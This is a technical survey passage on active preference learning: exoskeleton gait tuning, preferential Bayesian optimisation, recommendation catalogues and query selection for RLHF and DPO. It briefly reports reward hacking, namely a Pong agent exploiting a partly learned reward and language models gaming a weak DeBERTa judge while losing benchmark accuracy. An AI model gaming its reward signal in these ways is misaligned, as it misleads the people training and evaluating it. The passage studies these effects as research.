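Their new method, LineCoSpar, considers only a small set of gaits in each trial. It starts from the gait with the highest estimate so far, picks a random direction, and places equally spaced points along the line through that gait. It adds every gait the person has already tried or suggested. It then computes its belief for this set alone, draws one function from that belief, and picks the gait with the highest value under that function.

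If each line has m points, the set contains at most m + 2(t − 1) gaits in trial t, however many parameters there are. With ten points per line, that is at most 68 gaits in the thirtieth trial, so the matrix has at most 4,624 entries instead of a trillion.

The drawback is that each search ignores almost the whole space. A line runs across the range of gaits, so the system can jump over a valley that would stop a gradient search. But in six dimensions, a random line will seldom pass close to any particular distant peak. Tucker and colleagues expect people's preferences to have a simpler structure than six separate parameters would suggest. For example, people who like short steps may also like quick ones.

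They first tested LineCoSpar on the Hartmann functions, two standard optimisation problems with three and six dimensions, averaging 100 runs on each. In three dimensions, LineCoSpar found good points faster than CoSpar. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lines, because LineCoSpar also used a different answer model (logistic). CoSpar couldn't run in six dimensions, so LineCoSpar was tested alone there.

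In another test, on 100 random six-dimensional polynomials, LineCoSpar reached high values within about 20 trials when it also received suggestions. However, the printed formula for these polynomials, Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ, simplifies to a weighted sum of the parameters. If the experiments used that formula, the functions were linear and had no misleading peaks, so the test was much easier than it sounds.

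### Six people in the exoskeleton

Six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton each completed 30 trials in about an hour. LineCoSpar adjusted six parameters: the length, duration, width and maximum height of the step, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Each person then compared the gait that LineCoSpar rated highest with four random ones, without knowing that the learning phase had ended.

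The six people preferred the system's choice in 20 of 24 comparisons. Four preferred it every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one only once. The chosen gaits varied widely between people, with step lengths from 8.4 to 17.7 cm, nearly the full range available.

The result shows that the system usually found a gait better than average, but beating a random gait is easy. If a person with consistent preferences tried 30 random gaits and remembered their favourite, it would beat a new random gait with probability 30/31, or about 97%. The study had no comparison group that did this, so it doesn't show that searching along lines is better than trying gaits at random. It does show that people can use the method with six parameters within an hour, which might be a reasonable time to spend on a fitting.

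### Continuous search with a cheap surrogate

A system can also search the continuous space of parameters directly, for example by using Bayesian optimisation, described earlier, usually with a Gaussian process as the model. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) adapted this approach to comparisons, which they call duels.

Their Gaussian process takes two options as input and predicts the probability that the first beats the second. The best option is the one with the highest average probability of beating a random opponent. To choose two options to compare, their most successful method draws a function from the fitted Gaussian process and takes the best option under that function. It then pairs that option with the opponent it has the most uncertain probability of beating.

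This differs from choosing the duel with the most uncertain answer. When two options are equally good, the answer stays uncertain however often the system asks about them. Exact volume removal has the same problem. Measuring uncertainty about the probability itself avoids this, because that uncertainty falls as answers come in.

The method did consistently well on four test functions, one with a single dimension and three with two, using 200 duels per run. On one of the two-dimensional functions, a method that treated neighbouring points as unrelated had still not quite converged after 4,000 duels. The theory covers continuous spaces, but the experiments searched a grid with 33 points per dimension. The grid made averages over opponents simple sums and allowed comparison with methods that require a finite set. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the model than for continuous search.

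*Active preference learning based on radial basis functions* (Bemporad and Piga, 2019) does search the continuum. Its method, which later papers call GLISp, replaces the Gaussian process with a simpler surrogate, a function that stands in for the person's unknown preferences. The surrogate is a sum of bumps centred on the options already tried. The system sets the heights of the bumps so that every preferred option gets a lower value than its rival by some margin, with a penalty for each answer it can't satisfy. This fitting problem is convex, so the system can't get stuck in a poor local optimum when solving it.

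The next option to try is the one that minimises

f̂(x)/ΔF − δz(x)

where f̂ is the surrogate and ΔF is its range over the options tried so far. The term z is zero at every option already tried and grows with distance from them, and δ sets how much the system explores. The person compares the new option with the best one so far.

To minimise this score, Bemporad and Piga use a particle swarm, a set of points that move around the space and are drawn towards the best positions found so far. The swarm isn't guaranteed to find the global optimum, but the score is only a rule of thumb, so they don't need a very accurate answer. They report that, with the same number of comparisons, their method gets about as close to the best option as preferential Bayesian optimisation does, and sometimes closer, while using less computation.

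This search is much easier than synthesising a pair of drives. Since one option is fixed, the search adjusts only the parameters of the other, perhaps six numbers instead of 38, and it doesn't need to simulate anything. With 30 earlier options and six parameters, one evaluation of the score takes 180 subtractions and a little more arithmetic, so a swarm can try 10,000 positions in well under a second. Each step of Sadigh's search had to compute two drives and average over many weight vectors.

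The saving depends on someone having already described the behaviour with a few parameters. Engineers often have such a description when they tune a controller, as in the 2026 study of objects joined by springs. Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2021), in *C-GLISp*, extended the method to controllers whose safe or feasible settings are unknown in advance. The method is still in use. *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization* (2025) compares a new version with the original using a vehicle's vertical acceleration and pitching.

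### More dimensions in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly keeps the Gaussian process and changes how the system searches. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports that existing methods have mainly handled problems with low or medium numbers of dimensions, and that searching the whole space becomes inefficient beyond that. Its methods confine the search to a trust region, a neighbourhood that the system adjusts as it learns, and use estimated slopes to refine promising options. They were particularly effective on high-dimensional problems with steep peaks. Like LineCoSpar, they make the search easier by covering only a small part of the space at each step.

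Other work improves the score. González and colleagues had tried a score that predicts how much each possible answer would improve the best option, but it required updating the model for every imagined answer, and they could run it only in one dimension. In *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, Wu and Gardner (2026) derive an exact formula for a similar look-ahead score. Their score often outperformed existing ones on benchmark problems, but they also describe a case where it does poorly.

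Even with a better score, the model still takes computation and memory to run. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) notes that Gaussian processes scale poorly in both as the number of dimensions and answers grows, and describes them as less suitable for fine-tuning language models.

### The best gait or the whole landscape

CoSpar, LineCoSpar and GLISp all look for the best option. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from learning a person's whole preference landscape, which calls for different questions. Suppose a system is sure that someone likes gaits A and B more than C and D, but doesn't know the order within either pair. Comparing C with D could provide as much information as comparing A with B. But only comparing A with B can change which gait the exoskeleton should use, so a system looking for the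 best gait has no reason to ask about C and D.

Both comparisons are useful for learning a person's preferences across all gaits, but LineCoSpar's lines are a poor choice for this because they always pass through the current favourite. In each trial, ROIAL instead picks 500 gaits at random from a grid of 1,750 and chooses the one with the highest information gain. Because this means trying gaits all over the grid, the person also labels each gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good, and ROIAL avoids those it predicts will be very bad.

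In simulations with three parameters, considering as few as five random points per trial worked almost as well as considering every point. This suggests that finding the exact maximum of a query score can matter very little, at least for smooth functions with few dimensions.

Three people tested ROIAL with four gait parameters. After 30 trials, which covered less than 2% of the grid, ROIAL predicted labels for ten further gaits, and most were within one category of the person's own. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because a system that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category unless the person said "very bad". The learned landscapes still showed more than a single best gait would. All three people strongly disliked the lowest settings of pelvis roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration.

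Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, also try to learn the reward function everywhere. They choose pairs of trajectories from a finite dataset because this takes less computation than continuous search. They avoid CoSpar's huge matrix because they never draw a function over the whole dataset. To score a pair, they need only the estimated rewards of its two trajectories and the variance g of the difference between those rewards. The matrices grow with the number of answers, so they have 30 rows after 15 questions, even if the dataset contains thousands of trajectories.

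When the two estimates are equal, their approximation to the information gain is

1 − √(c / (c + 2g)), where c = π ln(2) σ²

and σ measures the noise in the person's answers. Two identical trajectories have g = 0 and score zero. If g is 4σ², the score is 0.54 bits. The system therefore favours pairs whose difference in reward is uncertain because it has yet to learn about it.

The difference in aim also affects how to test a system. Most random drives barely move, so a test on random pairs would mainly measure how well the system predicts preferences between such drives. Bıyık and colleagues therefore chose test trajectories for their simulations that were well spread out in feature space. On this test set, active questions led to faster learning than random ones. The Gaussian process did better than a linear reward model when the true reward was quadratic, and could match it when the true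 reward was linear.

They also asked ten people to teach a robot a form of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different score. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and each method used 15 questions.

| Method | Correct predictions on random pairs | Rating of the final shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
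| Linear reward, active questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The linear reward did badly because its best shot always lies at an extreme of speed and angle, while many of the targets were in the middle. For the final shot, a more flexible reward function mattered more than well-chosen questions. Learning the whole reward function would also help if somebody removed the favourite target, because the robot could aim for the second favourite. A system that had looked only for the best shot might have to start asking questions again.

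This approach still depends on describing each trajectory with a small number of features. Bıyık and colleagues make this assumption because the computation becomes heavy in high dimensions, and they consider using the raw trajectory instead unrealistic in many cases.

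## Recommendation catalogues with a million items

An online bookshop only needs to find one book the customer will like. Its catalogue is finite, but a million books make about 500 billion pairs, far too many to score. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) therefore treat the catalogue as if it were continuous. They use gradient ascent to find a good question about invented items, then replace those items with real ones. On their largest problem this took 1 to 3 seconds per question, while a standard method that searches the catalogue took nearly 18. But the questions were not always as good, and the researchers didn't time some of the simplest ways of searching the catalogue.

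### What a better recommendation is worth

As in the driving examples, the reward is a linear function w·x, where x now holds an item's features and w the customer's weights. The features needn't mean anything to a person. For books and films, Vendrov and colleagues used features that an algorithm had learned from other people's ratings. A query is a slate of k items from which the customer picks a favourite. The logistic answer model, or its extension to more than two options, gives the probability of each choice.

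Expected value of information, or EVOI, scores a query by how much the answer should improve the final recommendation:

EVOI = Σᵣ p(r) · max_y E[w·y | r] − max_y E[w·y]

Here r runs over the k possible answers and y over the whole catalogue. The sum is the expected reward of the best recommendation the system could make after the answer, and the last term is the expected reward of the best one it could make now.

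*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives an example with four laptops in which half the customers care only about speed and half only about battery life.

| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

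Without asking anything, the shop can do no better than 0.55. If it asks customers to choose between laptops 1 and 4, and they make no mistakes, it learns which kind of customer it has and can recommend a laptop worth 1, so the EVOI is 0.45. Asking about laptops 2 and 3 would be just as good if customers made no mistakes, because the answer also reveals the customer's type and the shop can then recommend laptop 1 or 4. But laptops 2 and 3 are hard to tell apart, and if customers choose correctly only 73% of the time, the EVOI of that question falls to 0.19.

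Unlike information gain, EVOI is zero for a question whose answer can't change the recommendation. If the shop sold only one laptop, every question would have an EVOI of zero, however much the answer revealed about the customer.

*Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (2014) shows that a system that plans one question ahead loses nothing by asking only about slates, because no other question with k possible answers can beat the best question of the form "which of these k is best?"

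### The cost of one score

Scoring a pair of drives by information gain takes one inner product per belief sample. Scoring a query by EVOI takes far more computation, because the system has to find the best item in the catalogue for each possible answer. With N items, m belief samples and k possible answers, the system averages over the m samples for every combination of item and answer, and the formula for each answer's probability has k terms. The total is on the order of N·m·k² operations.

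With a million items, 500 samples and slates of five, scoring one slate takes about 1.25×10¹⁰ operations, and there are about 8×10²⁷ possible slates. Viappiani and Boutilier point out a shortcut for linear rewards. The system computes the average weight vector given each answer, then takes a single inner product between that average and each item. With 50 features, scoring one pair this way takes about 100 million multiplications. Scoring every pair would still take about 1,600 years at a billion multiplications per second.

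Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin had faced the same problem in *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2003), with a system that asks people to rate items. They reduced the computation during a conversation by preparing prototypes in advance and computing bounds on EVOI.

The standard discrete method for slates is greedy. It starts with the item that has the highest expected reward, then tries every other item as the second member, keeps the best, and continues until the slate is full. It tries at most k·N slates instead of 8×10²⁷. It also uses a simpler score, the expected reward of the item the customer would pick from the slate, so it doesn't have to search for a later recommendation. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that for customers who make no mistakes, the slate with the best such score also has the highest EVOI, so a shop can show good products and ask a good question with the same slate.

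### Query iteration

The proof relies on query iteration, a procedure that Viappiani and Boutilier introduced in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010). It replaces each item in a slate with whatever the system would recommend if the customer picked that item. In the laptop example, a customer who picks laptop 2 cares about speed and should get laptop 1, and a customer who picks laptop 3 should get laptop 4. The question about laptops 2 and 3 therefore becomes a question about laptops 1 and 4, and repeating the replacement doesn't change it.

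If customers make no mistakes, this replacement never lowers the EVOI. Under the old slate, the system decides which of the new items each customer gets. If it shows the new items directly, customers choose for themselves, so they can't end up with an item they like less.

Query iteration is a local search, so its result depends on where it starts, and it can stop at a mediocre slate. It can even end at a slate with only one item, which has an EVOI of zero. A good starting slate has the item with the highest expected reward, plus the item with the highest reward under each of k − 1 weight vectors drawn from the belief. The system redraws any vector whose best item doesn't score higher under that vector than every item already on the slate. If answers are error-free, query iteration from this starting slate can't end at a one-item slate.

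In 2020, Viappiani and Boutilier tested the method on catalogues of 81 to 506 items. Query iteration took 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per slate, and greedy selection took 0.03 to 0.13 seconds. Updating the belief was the slowest step because the program had to draw 50,000 new samples every few questions, which took around 30 to 60 seconds, depending on the catalogue.

### Searching among invented items

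Vendrov and colleagues object that query iteration has to go through the whole catalogue for every answer at every step. They replace the k items with k vectors that can take any values, so a slate of five items with 50 features becomes 250 adjustable numbers. The quantity to maximise is

(1/m) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(j | wᵢ) · wᵢ·yⱼ

where wᵢ is a belief sample and yⱼ is the item the system recommends if the customer picks xⱼ. The items on show, x₁ to x_k, determine the probabilities. Every part of the formula is differentiable, so standard machine-learning software can compute the gradient and run the search.

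The simplest version, ContFree, uses the same vectors for the items shown to the user and the recommendations, which the theory behind query iteration justifies. One evaluation of the formula then takes roughly m·k·d multiplications, where d is the number of features, regardless of the catalogue's size. In the largest test, that is 125,000 multiplications. ContFree needs a limit on the length of the vectors, because with a linear reward the search could otherwise raise the score indefinitely by making the invented items more extreme.

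ContAlter is slower but more accurate. It alternates between adjusting the items on show by gradient ascent and looking up the best real recommendation for each answer. Vendrov and colleagues also tried two other methods, looking up real items at every step and adding a penalty for distance from the nearest real item. They left both out of the tests on their largest dataset because each requires constant passes through the catalogue.

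The optimiser adjusts the features directly, so it needs no simulator. The function still has several peaks, and Vendrov and colleagues ran each search from ten starting points.

### Getting back to real items

A customer can't choose between books that don't exist, and replacing each invented book with the nearest real one can ruin the question, as with the ideal pairs of Nadagouda and colleagues. Suppose half of all readers like humour (weight 1), half dislike it (weight −1), and nobody cares about length. Humour and length are both measured relative to the average book. The search produces two invented books, and the shop has four real ones.

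| Book | Humour | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Invented 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Invented 2 | −5 | −1 |
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | −3 |
| C | 12 | 0 |
| D | −12 | 0 |

The invented pair makes a good question because the two kinds of reader would almost always choose differently. The real books nearest to that pair are A and B, which differ only in length. Every reader is indifferent between them, so asking about them has an EVOI of zero.

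Vendrov and colleagues instead apply one step of query iteration. A reader who picks the first invented book probably likes humour, so the best real book for that reader is C, while the best for a reader who picks the second is D. The system asks about C and D, and the answer raises the expected reward of its recommendation from 0 to 12. If the same item is best for two answers, the method uses the next best item for one of them.

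If customers make no mistakes, Viappiani and Boutilier's theory guarantees that replacing a slate's invented items with real ones this way does not lower its EVOI. Under the logistic model, the replacement can lower the EVOI of a pair by at most about 0.28τ. The model divides rewards by the temperature τ before computing choice probabilities, so τ controls how often customers make mistakes.

How reassuring this is depends on the data. For the film ratings that Vendrov and colleagues used, τ was 0.01, so the possible loss was about 0.003, compared with an EVOI of 0.083 for the first question. For the book ratings τ was 0.1, and the possible loss was 0.028, about a third of the EVOI. (This is a worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller.)

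### Seconds per question

The tests used film ratings from MovieLens and book ratings from Goodreads. The table gives the average number of seconds to produce one question on a 12-core workstation.

| Dataset | Items | Belief samples | Slate size | Greedy | ContAlter | ContFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 1,682 | 943 | 2 | 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.88 |
| MovieLens | 1,682 | 943 | 5 | 0.04 | 2.71 | 0.95 |
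| Goodreads | 200,000 | 100 | 2 | 0.14 | 2.24 | 0.78 |
| Goodreads | 1,000,000 | 100 | 2 | 0.77 | 2.54 | 0.85 |
| Goodreads | 1,000,000 | 500 | 2 | 4.26 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| Goodreads | 1,000,000 | 500 | 5 | 17.62 | 3.14 | 1.00 |

Greedy's time rises by a factor of more than 1,700 from the first row to the last, while the continuous methods hardly slow down. But at a million items, with 100 samples and pairs, greedy was still slightly faster than ContFree and more than three times as fast as ContAlter.

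Vendrov and colleagues also report that exhaustive search took over a day on MovieLens, although 1,682 films make only 1.4 million pairs. The program or the more demanding score may account for part of that time. Viappiani and Boutilier scored every pair in their catalogue of 506 items in 41 seconds, using the simpler slate score and 50,000 belief samples. At that rate, 1.4 million pairs would take about eight minutes. However, 1,682 films make about 10¹⁴ slates of five, and no plausible improvement to the program would make exhaustive search of those practical.

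### How good the questions were

Vendrov and colleagues measured quality by simulating customers with known weights and tracking regret, here the difference in reward between the customer's favourite item and the one the system would recommend. The table covers MovieLens and an artificial catalogue of 5,000 items with random features. "Sampled favourites" means drawing two weight vectors from the belief and showing the item with the highest reward under each, with no further search. It is the catalogue version of dueling posterior sampling, with a lookup in place of the planner.

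| Method (pairs) | EVOI of first question, artificial | Questions to cut regret by about 90%, artificial | Same, MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 3.36 | – | 6 |
| Query iteration | 3.33 | 7 | 6 |
| Sampled favourites | 3.27 | 7 | 5 |
| ContAlter | 3.27 | 5 | 6 |
| Greedy | 3.08 | 7 | 6 |

ContAlter did about as well as the discrete methods. It needed fewer questions on the artificial catalogue, but that test had only 20 simulated customers. With slates of five films, the greedy method's first question was slightly better than ContAlter's (EVOI 0.167 against 0.157), and the leading methods all needed three or four questions.

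Finding the best next question didn't help much. On MovieLens, exhaustive search reduced regret fastest over the first two questions and then lost its lead to sampled favourites. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) explains why this can happen. A score computed one question ahead leaves out the value of later questions, so it can underrate a question that is useful only in combination with another.

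The continuous methods did worse on Goodreads. Vendrov and colleagues first started the search from slates that divided the belief samples into equal groups, as they had on the other datasets, but regret fell more slowly than with the best discrete methods. When they started from sampled favourites instead, the results became competitive. They suspect that the evenly divided slates miss some structure in the space of books, which leaves the search at poor local optima. The EVOI of the first question was about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for the other methods.

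A mismatch in temperature settings may also have contributed. The simulated readers had a temperature of 0.1, so when the rewards of two books differed by 0.1, they picked the better one only 73% of the time. The continuous search used a temperature of 0.02, at which they would pick it 99% of the time, so it searched for questions suited to much more reliable readers. The artificial catalogue had the same mismatch, but its rewards were so much larger that the mismatch would hardly have mattered.

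### Questions about a few attributes

People often can't compare two whole items, for example when they haven't seen either film. Vendrov and colleagues therefore also generated questions about attributes, such as comedy or drama. They described 10,307 films by 100 tags and let each tag's value vary between 0 and 1 during the search. A penalty that grew over time pushed a chosen number of tags towards 1 and the rest towards 0.

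For small slates with one tag per option, the continuous search beat greedy selection and came close to the best possible question. Greedy selection did better with larger slates and several tags per option, even though there are many more combinations in that case. It adds one piece at a time, so it doesn't have to search every combination. It slows down when there are many pieces to choose from, but here there were only 100 tags.

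Informative tags can also make odd questions. For example, the search chose the tag "predictable". Vendrov and colleagues note that people who like such films probably wouldn't describe them that way, and name user studies as future work.

### When continuous search becomes the easier one

In the four timings for pairs, greedy selection took 6 to 9 billionths of a second per item per belief sample. It should therefore become slower than ContFree when the number of items times the number of samples exceeds roughly 110 million, and slower than ContAlter above roughly 330 million. By the same reasoning, for slates of five with 500 samples, it should become slower than ContFree at about 57,000 items and slower than ContAlter at about 180,000.

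With a million books, Vendrov and colleagues measured only time, and they used the evenly divided start, which had produced the weaker questions. They measured the quality of the Goodreads questions with 200,000 books, where greedy took 0.14 seconds and was much faster than either continuous method. So they never show a continuous method that is both faster than greedy and as good on the same problem. Starting from sampled favourites would probably close some of the quality gap at a million books, with a modest increase in time.

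They also didn't time sampled favourites as a separate method, and they say that the competitive methods missing from the timings don't scale. That claim is hard to reconcile with the operation count. Finding the favourites of five weight vectors among a million books takes 250 million multiplications, the same number ContFree needs to return to real items at the end. Query iteration takes about as many per step. Sampled favourites and query iteration should therefore both remain practical with a million items, and both gave good first questions on Goodreads. The evidence shows that continuous search can be faster than trying every item against every belief sample, but a discrete method can also avoid that work.

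The driving problem is far below the crossover. With a pool of 1,000 drives and 1,000 belief samples, the product is one million, less than a hundredth of the threshold for ContFree, so greedy selection would take about a hundredth of a second.

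## Queries drawn from an agent's or language model's own output

Nobody has a list in advance of everything a game-playing agent might do or a language model might write, so systems that train such models on preferences usually take the options from the model's own output. The model has to produce output anyway in order to learn, so collecting a pool of options takes almost no extra work. The system can then use a query score to choose which of them to ask about.

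### Short clips of an agent at work

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games using human comparisons of the agents' own behavior. While the agent acts, the system cuts pairs of one-to-two-second clips from its trajectories and asks a person which clip is better. The answers train a neural network to predict reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm keeps adjusting the agent's policy to earn more reward under the updated predictions.

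The system draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it will show. Three reward networks, each trained on a different random sample of the answers, predict which clip the person will prefer, and the system shows the pairs on which their predictions vary most. For 700 questions, it scores about 7,000 pairs over all of training, whereas the robot systems described earlier scored 500,000 for every batch of ten questions.

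Christiano and colleagues call this score a crude approximation and would have preferred to use the expected value of information. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes the method as having each network vote for one of the two clips. If that is right, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of networks that vote for a given clip. With three networks, this is 0 when they all agree and 2/9 when they don't, so the score can't rank the pairs that split the vote. Two nearly identical clips may also split it, because predictions of 51%, 49% and 51% count as two votes against one. Using the variance of the predicted probabilities would avoid both problems.

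With 700 answers, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. The researchers then used simulated answers to test which parts of the method mattered, removing parts of it and comparing the results. In some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement gave worse results than choosing them at random.

Asking all the questions at the start of training worked poorly. In the game Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally could go on forever. The reward network had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the agent maximised that part.

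Labels were also fairly cheap. The researchers estimated that 5,000 Atari answers took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing. Halving the number of questions would have saved only about $18 per run.

### Why systems rarely synthesise clips or text

Searching over raw video would mean adjusting far more numbers than the 38 in Sadigh's driving search, and most settings of the pixels look like static. Christiano and colleagues also didn't assume they could put the agent into any state, so a synthesised clip might show a situation the agent couldn't reach.

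Text is also hard to search because a language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a gradient search can't move through them in small steps because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. The search could instead adjust the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but it would usually end at vectors that match no token, much as the search for book questions ended at books that don't exist.

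An optimiser can also exploit errors in the reward model. Neural reward models are reliable only near their training data, and a search for maximum disagreement between networks tends to move away from that data. It might find gibberish on which the networks disagree because they were not trained on anything like it. A person's answer would then mostly improve the networks' predictions about gibberish.

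This happens easily even in ordinary training. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained language models using DeBERTa, a fairly weak model, as the judge of their responses. According to that judge, the trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting versions, but their accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 percentage points. A direct search over text would be even less constrained to sensible responses. Sampling from the language model limits the questions to text that the model would plausibly write, though it doesn't correct the judge's errors.

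### A pool that moves

A pool of an agent's own clips changes as the agent learns, whereas the 500,000 random driving pairs were the same for every question. Later clips can therefore show behaviour that no early pool would contain. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 questions in less than an hour. An untrained robot is very unlikely to do a backflip, so the pool probably contained none until training had brought the robot's behaviour closer to one.

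Drawing queries from the agent's own output matters more with a neural reward than with a linear one. With a linear reward over a few well-chosen features, a system can learn what makes a good drive by comparing bad ones. A neural network's predictions may be wrong about behaviour unlike its training data, so it needs new queries whenever the agent starts doing something new. A fixed pool still makes sense if new runs are dangerous or expensive. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* covers this case, in which the system selects pairs from recorded data and never runs the agent to get more.

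A query pool that changes with the policy leaves out behavior the policy never produces. If early answers wrongly teach an agent to avoid a shortcut, later clips won't show it, so nobody gets the chance to correct the mistake.

Choosing which sampled responses to ask about can make rare behaviour more common in the questions, but only if the behaviour appears in the samples. Suppose a language model gives an unusual kind of response once in 1,000 attempts. If the system asks about two random responses to each of 1,000 prompts, about two of the questions will include that kind. If it samples 20 responses per prompt, about 20 prompts will have one available, and the system could use a good score to pick them all out. But if the model gives the response once in a billion attempts, the 20,000 samples will almost certainly not include it.

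One remedy is to get candidates from more than one policy. Lindner and colleagues added clips from policies they had trained for other plausible reward functions. This usually improved the results, but made them worse in one swimming task. The planner used by Liu and colleagues adds variety with less computation, because its pool includes plans that the agent considered and rejected.

### Informative questions about irrelevant behaviour

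A pool can also contain too much old behaviour. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms store all past experience in a replay buffer and keep learning from it. If the system searches the whole buffer for clips on which its networks disagree, it tends to choose clips of things the agent no longer does, because the networks have been trained on few answers about them. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an agent that has to cross a 10 × 10 square to reach a goal. The clips with the most disagreement typically lay outside the area the current policy visited. The answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to help the agent choose its next move.

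Their own method, QPA, doesn't score queries and instead picks clips at random from the ten most recent trajectories. It uses a single reward network, takes half of the agent's training data from those recent trajectories, and cuts each labelled clip into many shorter ones to get more training examples. With simulated answers and the same number of questions, QPA performed better than PEBBLE and SURF, which used disagreement, on six simulated movement tasks and three robot-arm tasks.

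Part of this gain came from the other two changes. When Hu and colleagues added the changes one at a time, recent questions helped, but the method also needed the recent training data to work well. They tried drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer, in case the agent needed to explore more, but performance fell.

The disagreement methods in the main comparison searched the whole buffer, so the results don't show that disagreement is a bad score for recent clips. Old clips also can't explain why disagreement sometimes hurt in the 2017 experiments. The 2017 system learned only from current behaviour, and Hu and colleagues point out that such methods don't have this mismatch. The crude score may have been the cause there.

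Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, still use uncertainty, but only about the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. Lindner and colleagues had a similar aim. For a simplified problem with a finite list of responses, Li and Yan prove that the total shortfall after T rounds grows no faster than T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where the setting β limits how far the policy drifts from its starting point. With β = 1, the bound on the average shortfall per round falls about tenfold over 1,000 rounds.

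### Choosing prompts and responses for a language model

With a language model, a system can easily produce candidates by sampling more responses to a prompt. It then has to choose which prompts to label and which two responses to compare. Near-copies within a batch are less of a problem than in robotics, because each pair usually belongs to a different prompt. Many systems use the resulting preferences for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model.

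*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), an early test of active learning with ensembles of fine-tuned language models, reports no benefit over random sampling. On an artificial dataset, the ensemble was only slightly more accurate when its members agreed than when they disagreed, so disagreement was a poor guide to what the ensemble had yet to learn.

In each round, *ActiveDPO* (2025) takes 1,000 random prompts and generates three responses to each, which makes 3,000 possible pairs. It then selects pairs using a rule that requires computing gradients of the language model. The paper reports that this rule beat random choice and the other active methods with the same number of labels. One of those other methods did well on Google's Gemma model but worse than random choice on Llama-2, so an active method that works on one model can fail on another.

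Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, sample 20 responses per prompt from the latest version of the model, as a manageable substitute for searching all possible text. Each reward model in an ensemble votes for the response it scores highest, and the system computes the entropy of the votes, which is zero when they all agree. In each batch, the system sends the high-entropy prompts to the "oracle", a reward model that stands in for a person, and the ensemble labels the rest.

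For each prompt that goes to the oracle, AERO draws an ensemble member at random and takes the response to which that member gives the highest reward. It pairs this with the response whose reward relative to the first is most uncertain. AERO first removes pairs for which the individual members predict probabilities too close to 50%. It keeps a pair if half the members give one response a 90% chance of being preferred and half give it 10%, because each member's prediction is firm, but removes the pair if every member gives 50%. Information gain makes the same distinction by subtracting the noise in a person's answers.

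With up to 30,000 oracle labels, AERO had higher win rates than three other methods on two small models, although its lead over the best of them was modest on Llama. Some of this lead may come from the pairs that AERO's ensemble labels without the oracle. Online DPO, the simplest competitor, trains only on oracle-labelled pairs, so AERO gets more training pairs for the same number of oracle labels. The oracle also judged the win rates, and the DeBERTa results show how misleading it can be to use one judge for both training and testing.

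*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has the largest reported reduction in labels. Its method matched a standard method trained on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. The researchers extrapolate that the advantage will reach a factor of 1,000 with a million labels. Their method also changes the training signal and updates the model as answers arrive, while the standard method uses a dataset collected in advance, so choosing better questions may account for only part of the tenfold reduction.

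### Close calls or obvious winners

Researchers disagree about which pairs are best to query. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends pairs with nearly equal rewards, because it is hardest to predict which option will be preferred. It also gives a guarantee on the number of labels that adapts to the difficulty of the problem. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that pairs with a large difference in quality worked much better for training a language model.

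Melikidze and colleagues generated one response to each prompt from each of 30 language models, which makes 435 possible pairs per prompt. Each rule in the table picked one pair per prompt. The researchers used the selected pairs to train a language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The scores are improvements over the starting model, and they treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

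| Rule | Pair it picks | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The favourites of two sampled reward functions | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | A sampled best and a sampled worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
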